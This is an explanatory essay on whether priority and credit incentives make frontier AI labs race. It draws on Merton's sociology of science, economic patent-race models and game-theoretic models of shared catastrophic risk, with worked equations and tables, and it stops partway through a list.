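# Do credit and priority incentives drive dangerous racing among frontier AI developers?

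## What are credit and priority, and when is a race dangerous?

Priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery or reach a result. Scientists have long followed the priority rule, a convention that gives the first discoverer all or most of the credit and later ones little, even when the later ones did the same work independently. Patent law also favours whoever comes first, and technology companies often expect an early product to bring a lasting hold on customers, so inventors and companies, like scientists, have a reason to hurry.

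Frontier labs, the companies that develop AI systems at or near the highest current capability, have all of these reasons at once. The leading ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that an antitrust suit accuses these four of coordinating to slow AI development. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China also build large models. A common worry is that these companies race, meaning that each moves faster and takes less care than it otherwise would because it wants to get there before the others. How much of that comes from the wish for credit is an open question.

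Whether credit drives racing matters in practice because credit is relatively easy to change. Journals, prize committees, professional societies and newspapers decide who is credited as first, and they could change their habits without new laws or data centre inspections. If the wish for credit makes labs rush, such changes might improve safety considerably with little effort. If labs rush for other reasons, the same reforms would divert attention from regulation or agreements between companies, where it is needed more. They might even do some harm, since many researchers publish to get credit.

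### Why scientists fight over who was first

In the classic account, *The Normative Structure of Science*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942) described four norms to which scientists hold one another. They should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it (universalism). They should treat findings as common property ("communism", in a non-political sense). They should answer to their peers and not use science for private ends (disinterestedness). They should withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence (organized skepticism).

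The norm of common ownership explains the quarrels over priority. A physicist who finds a law of nature cannot charge for its use or leave it to her children. On Merton's account, she keeps only recognition and esteem, roughly in proportion to the importance of what she added. Boyle's only property in Boyle's law, for example, is his name on it. If recognition is all a scientist can own in a discovery, and it goes to whoever was first, then losing priority means losing nearly all the reward for the discovery. Merton therefore regarded concern with priority as a normal response to the rules of science.

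Recognition also depends on publication, so the reward encourages scientists to share their findings. Merton cites Henry Cavendish as an exception. Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, and later writers admired his genius but criticized him as selfish.

Merton took the argument further in a 1957 paper, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, which rejected the idea that scientists quarrel over priority because people are egotists or because science attracts egotists. He pointed out that modest scientists fought over priority too, and that bystanders with nothing to gain joined in because they felt someone had broken the rules. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to slow a race, because people made the conventions of credit and can change them more easily than they can reform vanity.

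One of Merton's cases is the quarrel between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz over the calculus. Newton began work on his version in 1666 and showed the manuscript to a few people. Leibniz began his own in 1674 and published first, in 1684. In 1699 a supporter of Newton publicly accused Leibniz of plagiarism. The Royal Society, with Newton as its president, later set up a committee to settle the dispute. The committee never asked Leibniz for his side, and Newton wrote its report, which found in his own favor. Historians now agree that the two men reached the calculus independently. Merton observed that whole nations take up such claims, yet the knowledge remains common property. Anyone could keep using the calculus while the two sides fought over credit for it.

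This dispute was hardly a race, however. Newton cared enough about priority to write the verdict in his own case, but he put off printing a full account of his notation until 1704, some 38 years after he began. So a strong wish to be known as first doesn't prove that anyone hurried.

The search for the structure of DNA is closer to what people mean by a race. Merton (1968), in *Behavior patterns of scientists*, discussed James Watson's memoir of that search and identified its main elements: the contest for priority, constant awareness of a champion rival, years of competition between the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and Caltech, and open ambition for the Nobel Prize. The wish to be first was present before the discovery, when it could still change how fast people worked. The pattern also appears in less famous cases. *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in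 Astronomy* (2018), which draws on interviews with astronomers, treats the demand for rapid first-author papers as participation in a race for priority.

### Four rewards for being first

Merton was writing about scholars who give their results away. A company can profit from being first in ways other than credit, so a reform that reduces one reward may not affect the others.

Credit is the public attribution of a result to a person or organisation, and the esteem that follows. One AI example involves the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a solution by its AI system and said it did not intend to claim the money, so the prize money was not its motive. It had also offered to recognise the priority of two mathematicians who, it believed, had already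 solved the problem. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that OpenAI executives put the cost of the work in the millions of dollars, and Wright (2026), in *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, noted that the solution has no clear practical application.

Prestige is accumulated esteem, and it helps a lab hire, raise money and sell. With the same theorem, for example, OpenAI said its goal in releasing the result was to report the progress of its models. News like that reaches engineers choosing an employer and investors choosing a stock, few of whom could follow the proof. Prestige also leads to more credit. *Tracing scientific influence* (2010) describes the Matthew effect, named by Merton in 1968, in which well-known scientists often receive more reward than obscure ones for the same contribution. If something like this holds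 for companies, a lab that wins early also gets more credit for its later results, so coming first is worth more than the immediate recognition.

Legal exclusivity is a right to stop others from using a result. A patent gives its holder this right for a term of years. Google, for instance, holds a United States patent on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Newton had no such right over calculus and could not have stopped Leibniz from using it. Merton thought patents incompatible with the scientists' norm of common ownership, because a patent gives its holder the exclusive right to use an invention and, often, to leave it unused. He also noted that some scientists took out patents to make sure the public could use their work, so holding a patent does not by itself show that the holder wants to exclude anyone.

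Unlike the other rewards, a lead in markets or in power doesn't depend on anyone acknowledging it. TechCentral's *Anthropic vs OpenAI and the bitter battle for the future of AI* (2026) describes the feud between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as shaping AI's biggest products and now the biggest stock market listings. A company that signs up business customers first, or enters a share sale with the stronger model, benefits even if a rival invented the method. Similarly, a lab or government with by far the most capable system would hold the advantage whether or not it was credited with the advance.

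These rewards encourage different behaviour, which gives an outside observer some evidence of which one a lab is pursuing. A lab must publish to get credit, but secrecy often helps it keep a market lead, and a trade secret (commercially valuable knowledge that a company keeps confidential) is worth most while competitors lack it. So one would expect a lab seeking credit to publish early and argue about dates, and a lab seeking a market lead to say little about its methods. In practice a lab can do both. OpenAI published its proof, along with a version for Lean, software that checks a mathematical proof step by step, but it produced the proof with an internal model.

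One reward can also lead to another. In the interviews with astronomers, recognition comes from grants and posts at prestigious institutions, though one might expect it only to lead to them. Something similar is probably true of AI companies, where a celebrated result helps to raise money, which buys computing power for the next attempt at one. This makes it very hard to identify a single motive for a lab. It is more useful to ask what the lab would do differently if one reward shrank and the others stayed the same.

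### From a reward to a danger

Racing can do good, as when two groups hurrying to develop the same vaccine save lives. It becomes dangerous only when the reward for being first makes competitors work faster, the extra speed makes them less careful, and the reduced care puts other people at risk. These are three separate causal claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Suppose a lab releases a new model in March but would have released it in May if it had less to gain from being first. In that case, the reward for being first moved the release up by two months. The incentive to be first depends on the prize gap, which is what the winner gets minus what the runner-up gets. A large reward that both would receive anyway gives neither a reason to finish first.

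Nobody ever observes the May release, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that stand in for it, such as similar projects with rewards of different sizes, or the same lab before and after a change in what first place is worth. Even these comparisons can mislead, because important problems attract both more credit and more effort. Researchers might work quickly on a famous problem because they find it interesting, and a correlation between reward and speed alone would not distinguish that interest from a desire for credit.

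Press accounts of the AI industry rarely separate credit from other motives for rivalry. *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), written by Reuters journalists, suggested that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) argued that the schism between them led to a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models. Both claims are plausible, but they concern rivalry as a whole, which can involve money, personal dislike and fear as well as credit. Neither article shows what would happen if only the credit shrank.

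Taking away the credit might change nothing. If fear of losing customers is enough on its own to make the lab release in March, it would still release in March without the credit, even if its researchers sincerely want prizes. Their desire for credit is therefore weaker evidence that credit affects the release date than it seems. Measuring that effect means comparing what the lab did with what it would have done for less credit, with its other reasons to hurry still in place.

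Whether speed lowers care depends on what the lab would have done with the two extra months. Care here means the effort put into finding and fixing dangers: tests before release, security, monitoring, and a willingness to wait when a test goes badly. The lab might have spent April on more safety tests. But if it would have spent that time making the model cheaper to run, the rush cost its customers some money without reducing safety. A lab can also speed up by hiring more people and buying more computers, without cutting any tests. And a lab whose prestige would suffer from a public failure has a selfish reason to be careful, so wanting esteem could in principle slow it down.

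To settle whether competition weakens safety testing, researchers would need to compare periods of strong and weak competition, using records of how long tests ran, how many people worked on them and which promised checks the lab skipped. These records would take some judgement to interpret, because better tools can shorten a test without weakening it, and a test that stays the same length may no longer be enough if the systems become more dangerous.

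The danger of a race also depends on who gets hurt. A mathematician who rushes out a false proof usually suffers only some embarrassment when colleagues find the gap. Merton thought that competition for priority may tempt scientists to get ahead of rivals by illicit means, but that they have little opportunity to do so because their results are public and fellow experts can test them. Much of that protection disappears when a company keeps its models and methods private, and outside testing comes too late if the harm has already happened. Merton's reasons for thinking competition in science is fairly safe therefore do not carry over to frontier labs without further argument.

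An AI system that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms people who had no part in the race and no share in the prize. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The hazard externality of an AI race is the danger from one lab's speed that falls on others, and that the lab therefore ignores when it chooses how fast to go. Showing that it exists would require cases in which outsiders were harmed, or nearly harmed, and more care would have prevented it. An accident at a hasty lab is not enough, since careful labs have accidents too. There is no record of past disasters for the largest dangers that people fear from AI, so the evidence has to come from near misses and from models of how such a disaster might happen, which is much less certain than a count of accidents would be.

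## Why does a prize for being first make competitors hurry?

Between 1979 and 1987, economists developed most of the theory of racing for a prize, with patents in mind. In a patent race, several firms invest in research and the first to succeed wins exclusive rights to the result. Such races are fairly common. According to IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), 10 to 11% of all patents are part of races, as are 16% of computing patents. The models require only a prize that goes mainly to whoever finishes first, so they fit a scientist who wants priority about as well as a drug company that wants a monopoly. They bear on the first of the three causal claims, that a reward for being first raises speed.

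### Racing and duplicated effort

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms competing for the same invention. Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research. Spending more raises its discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that no firm has yet. A firm with a discovery rate of 0.5 a year would take two years on average if it worked alone. The first firm to succeed wins a prize V, and the others get nothing.

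Suppose one firm's rate is x and the rates of all the firms together add up to X. The chance that the race is still open after t years is e^(−Xt). A prize won at that moment is worth only e^(−rt) times V at the start, because firms value later money less, at a discount rate r. Adding up over all possible dates gives the firm an expected prize of

xV / (r + X)

from which it subtracts what it spent.

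When the firm raises x, it gains by bringing the discovery forward, which is a real benefit, and by increasing its share x/X of the chance to win, which only takes from its rivals. The firm counts both gains, whereas a single owner of all the labs would ignore the second and spend less. Loury concluded that, for any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society. He also found that if research has economies of scale at low levels of investment, too many firms enter, because newcomers keep joining while there is profit to be made and much of their work duplicates what others are doing.

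In Loury's model, each firm spends less when another joins because its chance of winning has fallen, although the discovery still comes earlier on average. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption and got the opposite result. Loury's firms pay the whole cost upfront, while Lee and Wilde's mostly pay a running cost, like a payroll, until somebody wins. A faster rival then shortens the time a firm has to pay and makes staying in the race without winning less attractive, so each firm speeds up. With a prize of 1, a discount rate of 0.1 and a cost of half the square of the discovery rate, going from two firms to three lowers each firm's discovery rate from 0.50 to 0.46 under Loury's assumption but raises it from 0.70 to 0.81 under Lee and Wilde's.

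The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vickers (1985) noted in *Patent Races and Market Structure* that Lee and Wilde's firms spend more per year but for a shorter time, so each firm's total spending may still fall. Vickers also combined the two kinds of cost, with laboratories paid for at the start and researchers paid over time, and found that the effect of another rival on each firm's effort became ambiguous. AI companies pay for both data centres and staff, so these models don't establish whether one more competitor makes each of the others go faster.

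Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research can push innovation past the level that is best for society. They added that firms may research too fast while taking too little risk, where risk means trying approaches that might fail, not endangering the public. They did not show that competition always leads to too much research. In Vickers's account of their model, when firms can enter freely and each allows for its own effect on the date of discovery, each firm does too little research, and there may be too many or too few firms.

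### An example with two labs

Lee and Wilde's version is simple enough to solve by hand. Take two labs with discovery rates x and y. Each pays a running cost of half the square of its rate, so doubling its speed quadruples its yearly bill. When one of them succeeds, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. The discount rate r is 0.1 a year. The only addition to Lee and Wilde is that the loser may get something. The race is worth this much to the first lab:

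(xW + yL − x²/2) / (r + x + y)

The numerator is the lab's expected yearly gain, which is a chance x of collecting W plus a chance y of collecting L, minus the running cost. Dividing by r + x + y turns this yearly amount into a total, because the payments stop when somebody succeeds and lose value at the rate r until then.

The lab chooses the x that makes this value largest, taking its rival's y as given. Setting the derivative with respect to x equal to zero gives the first-order condition:

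(W − x)(r + x + y) = xW + yL − x²/2

If we divide both sides by r + x + y, the right-hand side becomes the value of the race to the lab, so W − x equals that value. The x on the left is the cost of a little extra speed. A lab therefore speeds up until that cost equals what it would gain by winning now instead of continuing to race.

Since the labs are identical, they end up at the same rate. Putting y = x into the condition and collecting terms gives

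(3/2)x² − (W − L − r)x − rW = 0

and the positive solution is

x = [W − L − r + √((W − L − r)² + 6rW)] / 3

With both labs at rate x, somebody succeeds at a combined rate of 2x, so the expected time to discovery is 1/(2x) years.

Suppose instead that the labs could agree on a common rate x and wanted to maximise the sum of their values. Because W + L is fixed at 1, how they divide the prize doesn't affect this sum. Each lab's average value is (x − x²/2)/(r + 2x), which is largest when x² + rx − r = 0.

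| Arrangement | Each lab's discovery rate | Expected time to discovery | Value to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, L = 0) | 0.70 | 0.72 years | 0.304 |
| 75/25 split | 0.39 | 1.27 years | 0.356 |
| Equal split | 0.15 | 3.28 years | 0.348 |
| Joint optimum | 0.27 | 1.85 years | 0.365 |

When the winner takes all, the labs finish more than a year sooner than they would jointly choose, and each is about a sixth worse off. Together they can expect to spend 35% of the prize on research before one of them succeeds, compared with 14% at the joint optimum. A lab with no competitor and the whole prize to itself would choose a rate of about 0.36, roughly half its rate in the race.

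### The prize gap matters more than the size of the prize

The total prize is the same in the first three rows of the table, but each lab's rate falls by more than three quarters as the prize gap closes. Increasing the total prize without changing the gap has much less effect. If a sponsor adds 0.5 to the payoffs of both winner and loser, so that W is 1.5 and L is 0.5, the total prize doubles but each lab's rate rises only from 0.70 to 0.74. If the sponsor instead adds the full 1 to the winner's payoff, the rate rises to 1.36.

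A loser can also end up worse off than if there had been no race, for example if the winner takes its customers. If the winner gets 1 and the loser loses 0.5, each lab's rate rises to 1.0, and neither gains anything from the race on average. Both keep going because a lab that dropped out would still face the loss. A larger loss speeds labs up in the same way as a larger prize, by widening the gap between winning and losing, so an outsider who sees only how fast the labs move can't tell whether fear of losing or hope of winning is driving them.

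Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, reached a similar conclusion in a more elaborate model, in which firms can change their effort over time, losers may profit by imitating the winner, and firms give up after a final date. She proved that a higher payoff to the winner speeds up research and a higher payoff to imitators slows it down. Vickers later showed that, when losers get nothing, her model gives the same answer as Lee and Wilde's if prizes and costs are discounted alike and the final date is far away. This gives some reassurance that the simpler model leaves out nothing essential.

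The equal split of credit in the table makes discovery slower than the labs themselves would like. Each lab gets the same reward whoever does the work, so each would prefer to free-ride on the other. They don't stop altogether, because a late prize is worth less to them than an early one. Reinganum adds that a firm also has reason to keep working when the rewards are equal because it can't be sure its rival will ever succeed.

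Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, raised this objection against legal scholars and economists who wanted the first inventor to share the market with later, independent inventors of the same thing. They argued that sharing can turn a race into a waiting game and encourage wasteful duplication. In their model, letting the winner take everything is better in a broad range of cases, especially in highly innovative industries.

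Between the two extremes is a split, about 64/36 in the example, at which the labs choose the joint optimum on their own. The loser's share then equals the value of still being in the race, so one lab's extra speed neither hurts nor helps the other. The labs race if the winner gets more than this and free-ride if it gets less. The right split depends on details that a journal or prize committee is unlikely to know, such as the discount rate. Lowering that rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would change the split to 60/40. Still, the example suggests that modest sharing can remove much of the hurry, since a 75/25 split already brings the labs most of the way from 0.70 to 0.27.

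### When a leader scares off the rest

In the model so far, neither lab can be ahead until one makes the discovery, because past work doesn't bring a lab any closer to it. Doraszelski (2003) calls such models memoryless. A firm that has searched for three years without success is in the same position as one that has just started. This assumption simplifies the algebra, but it is a strange way to describe a race.

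In the first model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of success grows with the time it has spent on research. The prize is large enough to support one firm but not two that both stay to the end. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival still in the race. From then on it would certainly stay, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything now. It drops out even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good as the leader's, and the leader continues without a rival.

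Competition returns once a follower has some way to overtake. One possibility is research in two stages, in which a lucky follower may complete the first stage before the leader does. Another is that firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out a case in which each firm can move one step per period cheaply, or two steps at more than double the cost, without seeing what its rival is doing in the same period. They found that:

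- A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows down to the cheap pace.
- A firm one step behind, if the finish isn't too far off, either quits or makes an expensive dash to catch up, and chooses between them at random so that the leader can't predict it. The leader randomises too, between the cheap and the expensive pace.
- Two firms that are level near the finish both go at full speed.

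The last case is especially wasteful because both firms pay for two steps when only one remains. If they finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm that has done more, even though the extra step adds nothing to the invention. A bigger prize makes level firms start sprinting further from the finish, but it has no effect when one firm is already two steps ahead. As the delay before firms learn of each other's progress shrinks to zero, the follower again drops out as soon as it falls behind. Secrecy about progress therefore tends to keep a race going, since it gives a follower time to catch up before the leader can respond.

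Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modeled a race in which progress depends partly on chance and competitors respond to each other along the way. In their main model the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race.

Vickers's thesis contains an earlier version with numbers. Two firms have to complete several stages of research, and the first to finish them all wins a prize of 1. The running cost is again half the square of the rate, but there is no discounting.

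| Stages left for the leader | Stages left for the follower | Leader's rate | Follower's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 |

When both firms have one stage left, their combined effort is more than twice what it is when one of them still has two. In the second case, the leader has about an 80% chance of winning. Having a rival close behind can also raise the leader's effort more than being close to the finish does. The leader's effort is 0.308 when it has two stages left and its rival is one stage behind, compared with 0.170 when it has one stage left and its rival is two stages behind.

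If AI development resembles these races, labs would probably hurry most when several are nearly level, and less if one pulled clearly ahead. That is a problem for anyone who wants both competition and caution, because competition authorities usually hope for a market with several equally strong labs. But in these models, a follower gives up only when it can see that it is behind and has nothing else to gain by continuing. An AI company with a weaker product can still sell it, so it may well stay in a race that a patent-seeker would leave.

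### What the models leave out

In these models, speed costs firms only money. In the two-lab example, a lab that raises its rate from 0.27 to 0.70 pays more than six times as much per year, but it never skips a test or submits a sloppy result, because the models assume every discovery is equally good. They therefore can't show that hurry lowers care, the second of the three claims. Real firms can also choose how much to finish before they claim a result. IPWatchdog reports that firms in technologies where races are frequent take out 53% more patents than others and seem to patent smaller steps instead of waiting for bigger milestones. This looks like racing, though it may partly reflect the kind of technology that attracts many competitors.

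The patent race models also assume that nobody outside the race gets hurt. Loury's finding that firms do too much research is about wasted spending, and it assumes the prize equals the discovery's value to society. If a vaccine is worth far more to the public than to its maker, even labs racing at full speed may be too slow. The rate of 0.27 that suits both labs may be too fast for everyone else if the discovery is dangerous, and the free-riding under an equal split might even be welcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on these models by adding a risk of catastrophe that the labs share, but its joint optimum still leaves out losses to anyone else.

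The models of leaders and followers also depend on every competitor knowing where the finish line is. Harris and Vickers (1985) assumed this in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The assumption is reasonable for a patent or a mathematical theorem, since the competitors know roughly what would count as success. It is much less clear what would count as winning in AI as a whole. A lab that doesn't know how many steps remain can't work out whether it is hopelessly behind, so it can't reason backward from the end of the race to decide that it should quit. Followers would then probably stay in for longer, and a leader would have less reason to slow down.

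Finally, most of these models have a single prize, whereas AI companies compete for one release after another. Vickers studied two firms that compete for a series of patents, each for a cheaper way to make the same product. When they compete fiercely on price, the firm with lower costs wins every patent and pulls further ahead. When competition in the market is gentler and each improvement is small, the firm that is behind has more to gain, and the firms take turns leading. If one win helps with the next, as the Matthew effect would suggest, a firm that loses a round loses more than that round's prize. If it can expect to catch up a few months later, it loses less and has less reason to hurry.

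## What do models of the AI race add when everyone shares the danger?

Economists who model AI races add two things that the patent-race models leave out: a lab can gain speed by taking less care, and a resulting catastrophe would harm its rivals too and leave no prize for anyone. In some of the models, this shared danger slows every lab down. In all of them, the economists assume the second causal claim, that speed lowers care, and work out how much care labs would give up if it were true.

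### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) began this line of work. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so cutting safety by 0.1 helps a team as much as 0.1 of extra capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", and it is also the prize gap between a team's own success and a rival's.

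Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

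or full safety if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. More teams make things worse because each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, while a little extra speed helps it as much as before. If e falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can also raise the danger. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, both choose full safety if they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a weak team has little hope of winning unless it cuts safety. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42%.

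In the public case, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going down to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the runner-up stops cutting safety there and the leader doesn't have to go any lower. A leader far enough ahead can therefore take full precautions, while evenly matched teams take almost none. This resembles the patent races in which firms compete hardest when they are level.

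Both results have exceptions. When the prize gap is small and capability matters little, public knowledge of teams' capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. And if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to come first among many teams.

### The number of competitors

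A lab can also take less care because it has spent its resources on speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. They found that dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

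A simpler version, which ignores the date of arrival, is enough to see why. Suppose N firms have equal resources and each puts a fraction a of them into speed. A firm's chance of being first is its fraction divided by the sum of everyone's, and if it is first, its AGI causes a disaster with probability a. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the others get nothing, but in a disaster every firm loses 1. If each firm does the best it can given what the others do, all of them choose a = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

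| Firms | Share of resources spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

Separate firms spend on speed here because, as in Loury's patent race, each can take some of the others' chance of winning. A single owner of all the resources would spend nothing on it, because nobody else could take the prize.

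With more than three firms, each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off but still races towards it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found a similar critical market size in their full model. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the five-firm example, a firm that spent nothing on speed would expect a payoff of −0.29 instead of −0.14. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the cutoff and more dangerous if it is above.

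One of the three economists had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numbers. In the model of Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, two competitors are the worst case and further ones make everyone more careful. Here restraint costs nothing except strength in the contest, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the most reckless developer. When one of several equally reckless developers goes a little further, it adds the same risk however many rivals it has, but it improves its own chance of winning by less when there are many. The pressure to go further is proportional to

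απ(N − 1) / (N(N + π))

where π is the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe and α measures how decisive a small advantage is. Going from two developers to three lowers this only if π is below 1. If the prize is worth more to a developer than avoiding the catastrophe, a third competitor makes matters worse in this model too. So economists don't have a general answer on whether fewer labs would be safer. It depends on how large the prize is, and on whether the danger comes from whoever wins or from whoever is most careless.

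### When labs can respond to each other

In the models above, each developer makes one decision and can't change it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The firms are in no danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

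The firms can race, which means always going at full speed. They can also pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does, and pausing if they have got ahead of it. In the simplest case the catastrophe rate has one constant value, λ, whenever capability is above the threshold. What matters then is which patterns of behaviour are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. There are three regions:

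- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual pacing is not. The right-hand side is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together, and the danger costs them less than that. They would race even if they trusted each other completely.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race too, since slowing down would give up ground and make things safer only for a while.
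- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not. A firm with a lead would now slow down for a time even against a rival that never does.

To illustrate the scale with invented numbers, suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 30% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away 20%, safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and both firms discount the future at 12% a year. The boundaries are then catastrophe rates of 5% and 15% a year.

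| Catastrophe rate above the safety threshold | Equilibria | Longest pause two level firms would accept | Longest concealment that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Racing only | None | None |
| 6% a year | Racing or pacing | 1.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 10% a year | Racing or pacing | 4.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 20% a year | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances | 6.4 years | Any length |

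Mutual pausing also depends on how far behind safety is. If safety needs longer to catch up than the time in the third column, the firms go back to racing, because during a pause the danger continues and they give up growth. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, these times would be ten times shorter.

Fudenberg and Koh's model treats a 3% yearly chance of catastrophe as low, though most people would probably find it intolerable. The model includes only the firms' lost profits in the cost of a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about other people's losses. In the low-risk region, trust and monitoring wouldn't help because the firms don't want to slow down.

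The last column covers hidden capabilities, where a rival can see a firm's new model only once the firm deploys it, after a lag of L years. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the other races from then on. In the intermediate region, pacing can therefore be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With any lag, racing is an equilibrium for two evenly matched firms at every level of danger.

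This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their analysis choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to work out how much risk they need to take. Firms that keep adjusting can respond to a rival's restraint with their own, but only if they can see it. Labs release one model after another, so repeated decisions seem closer to their situation, except perhaps in the last weeks before a launch.

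Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied firms that cannot resume once they stop. In one of their examples, two firms that split a prize evenly whatever their progress stop once the catastrophe rate reaches 0.3. If a one-unit lead brings a firm 73% of the prize, they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8. They also found that when a firm sufficiently doubts that its rival would ever stop, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because in its near winner-takes-all race a larger shared catastrophe widens the conditions under which competitors go ahead.

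Labs may not reason this carefully, and some models don't assume they do. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers copy whatever strategy seems to work best. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but have a setback with probability p. In a short race for a large final prize, the group is better off with everyone safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, unsafe development takes over even though it leaves the developers worse off. Below 33%, they do better on average by taking the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play a later game from the same family.

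### Splitting up the pressure to race

Gan tries to work out how much each reason to hurry contributes. Three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and 5% always goes to safety research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so slower progress leaves more time for it before the most dangerous models arrive. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. Each lab's payoff is

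e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here H is the catastrophe rate added up over the whole period, so e^(−H) is the chance of surviving the period. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is its discount rate. Π is a prize for commercial leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth if it survives without winning. A lab that finishes before its rivals has a higher p.

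One more month of delay lowers H by some amount. A lab accepts the delay if this benefit is larger than what the month costs it, and in Gan's baseline the cost has three parts:

- Discounting: the lab gets everything a month later, which costs it 0.25%.
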